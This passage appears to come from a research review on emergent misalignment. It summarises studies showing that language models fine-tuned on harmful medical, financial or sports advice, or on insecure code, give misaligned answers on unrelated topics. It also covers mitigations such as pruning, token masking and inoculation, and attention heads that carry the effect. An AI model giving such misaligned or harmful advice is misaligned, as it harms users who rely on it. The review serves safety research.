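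The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice, but they gave far fewer misaligned answers on other topics, whichever of the three domains they were trained on. Pruning weights chosen using one domain often had the same effect in another, while zeroing random weights did not. This is good evidence that some individual weights matter specifically for how far misalignment spreads. These weights lie in both attention and MLP matrices across the model, so the result doesn't favor one type of module.

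### Changing the data and keeping the location

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the training examples but always put adapters on all the attention and MLP projections of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their dataset combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They trained a separate model on harmful answers from each of the twelve combinations and tested each model on all twelve.

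Misalignment spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring gave more misaligned answers to tutoring requests, whatever the topic, than a model trained on harmful critiques. Misalignment spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The effect also depended on the test prompt. For example, a request to summarize a mathematical passage leaves little room for an answer that is both coherent and harmful.

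They repeated the test on a small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, so they could control how similar two topics or two tasks were. Task similarity again mattered more than topic similarity. The effects of harmful training also spread further across topics when the model had already learned the task well. A single average misalignment rate doesn't show this pattern of spread, which here came from the data.

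Smaller changes to the examples can have large effects. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token of the training answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its likelihood, then trained new models, leaving the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss. Emergent misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while leaving out an equal number of random tokens changed nothing. In Llama, the important tokens seemed to have more to do with how confidently the answers gave bad advice than with their medical vocabulary.

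Drake and Eberstadt got a similarly large effect by adding text to the training prompts, a method called inoculation. The added text presented the insecure code as requested by the user for a legitimate security exercise. With the same rank-32 adapters, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero. The method also weakened the narrow behavior, reducing insecure code from 28% to 10% of the coherent code the model wrote when tested.

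Rao and colleagues at first got a misleading result because the safe answers in their training data were much longer than the risky ones. Training on 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign their misaligned model almost at once, and further training on risky advice didn't misalign it again. Once they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again.

### Attention heads in three fine-tuned models

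Even if an adapter is in an MLP, attention has to carry its effect between positions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads involved in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each version was trained on harmful advice in one area (medicine, finance or sports), with rank-32 adapters on both attention and MLP projections.

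For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the difference between its layer 23 activations on misaligned and aligned answers to get a direction. Then they copied one head's output at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the activations at the end of the prompt moved in that direction. They ranked 368 heads this way. Three of the top five, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were the same in all three models, whereas three random sets of five would almost never share even one head.

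Besides chance, another possible explanation is that the shared heads rank highly after many kinds of fine-tuning. All three models started from the same weights, and these heads lie just below the layer where Haseeb and Tahir measured the effect. Ranking the heads of a model trained on good advice would test this, but Haseeb and Tahir used their good-advice model only to check what happens when heads are replaced.

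The replacement test gives stronger evidence that the heads affect behavior. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs while it wrote answers to nine questions, 16 times each:

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
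| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers didn't become less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, this recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference between fixed answers. By this measure, the heads are partly interchangeable.

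These results don't show that training changed the important weights in those heads. Replacing a head's output also removes changes passed on from earlier layers. An adapter confined to an MLP could therefore produce the same pattern, just as a ROME edit affects attention in later layers.

No published study appears to compare attention-only with MLP-only training on emergent misalignment. The rank-one experiments show that training a single MLP matrix can be enough to cause it, but not whether an attention matrix would do as well or would keep the harmful behavior closer to its training topic. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) has the nearest comparison, but it tested adapters for making reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. Adapters on the MLPs alone gave about the same balance of safety and reasoning as adapters on both attention and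 MLPs. Within the MLP, adapting the up projection alone worked well, while adapting the down projection alone worked noticeably worse. The study did not include attention-only adapters in that comparison.

A direct test would be to train attention and MLP adapters with equal numbers of weights on the same harmful advice, stop when both have learned it equally well, and then ask each model the eight unrelated questions.
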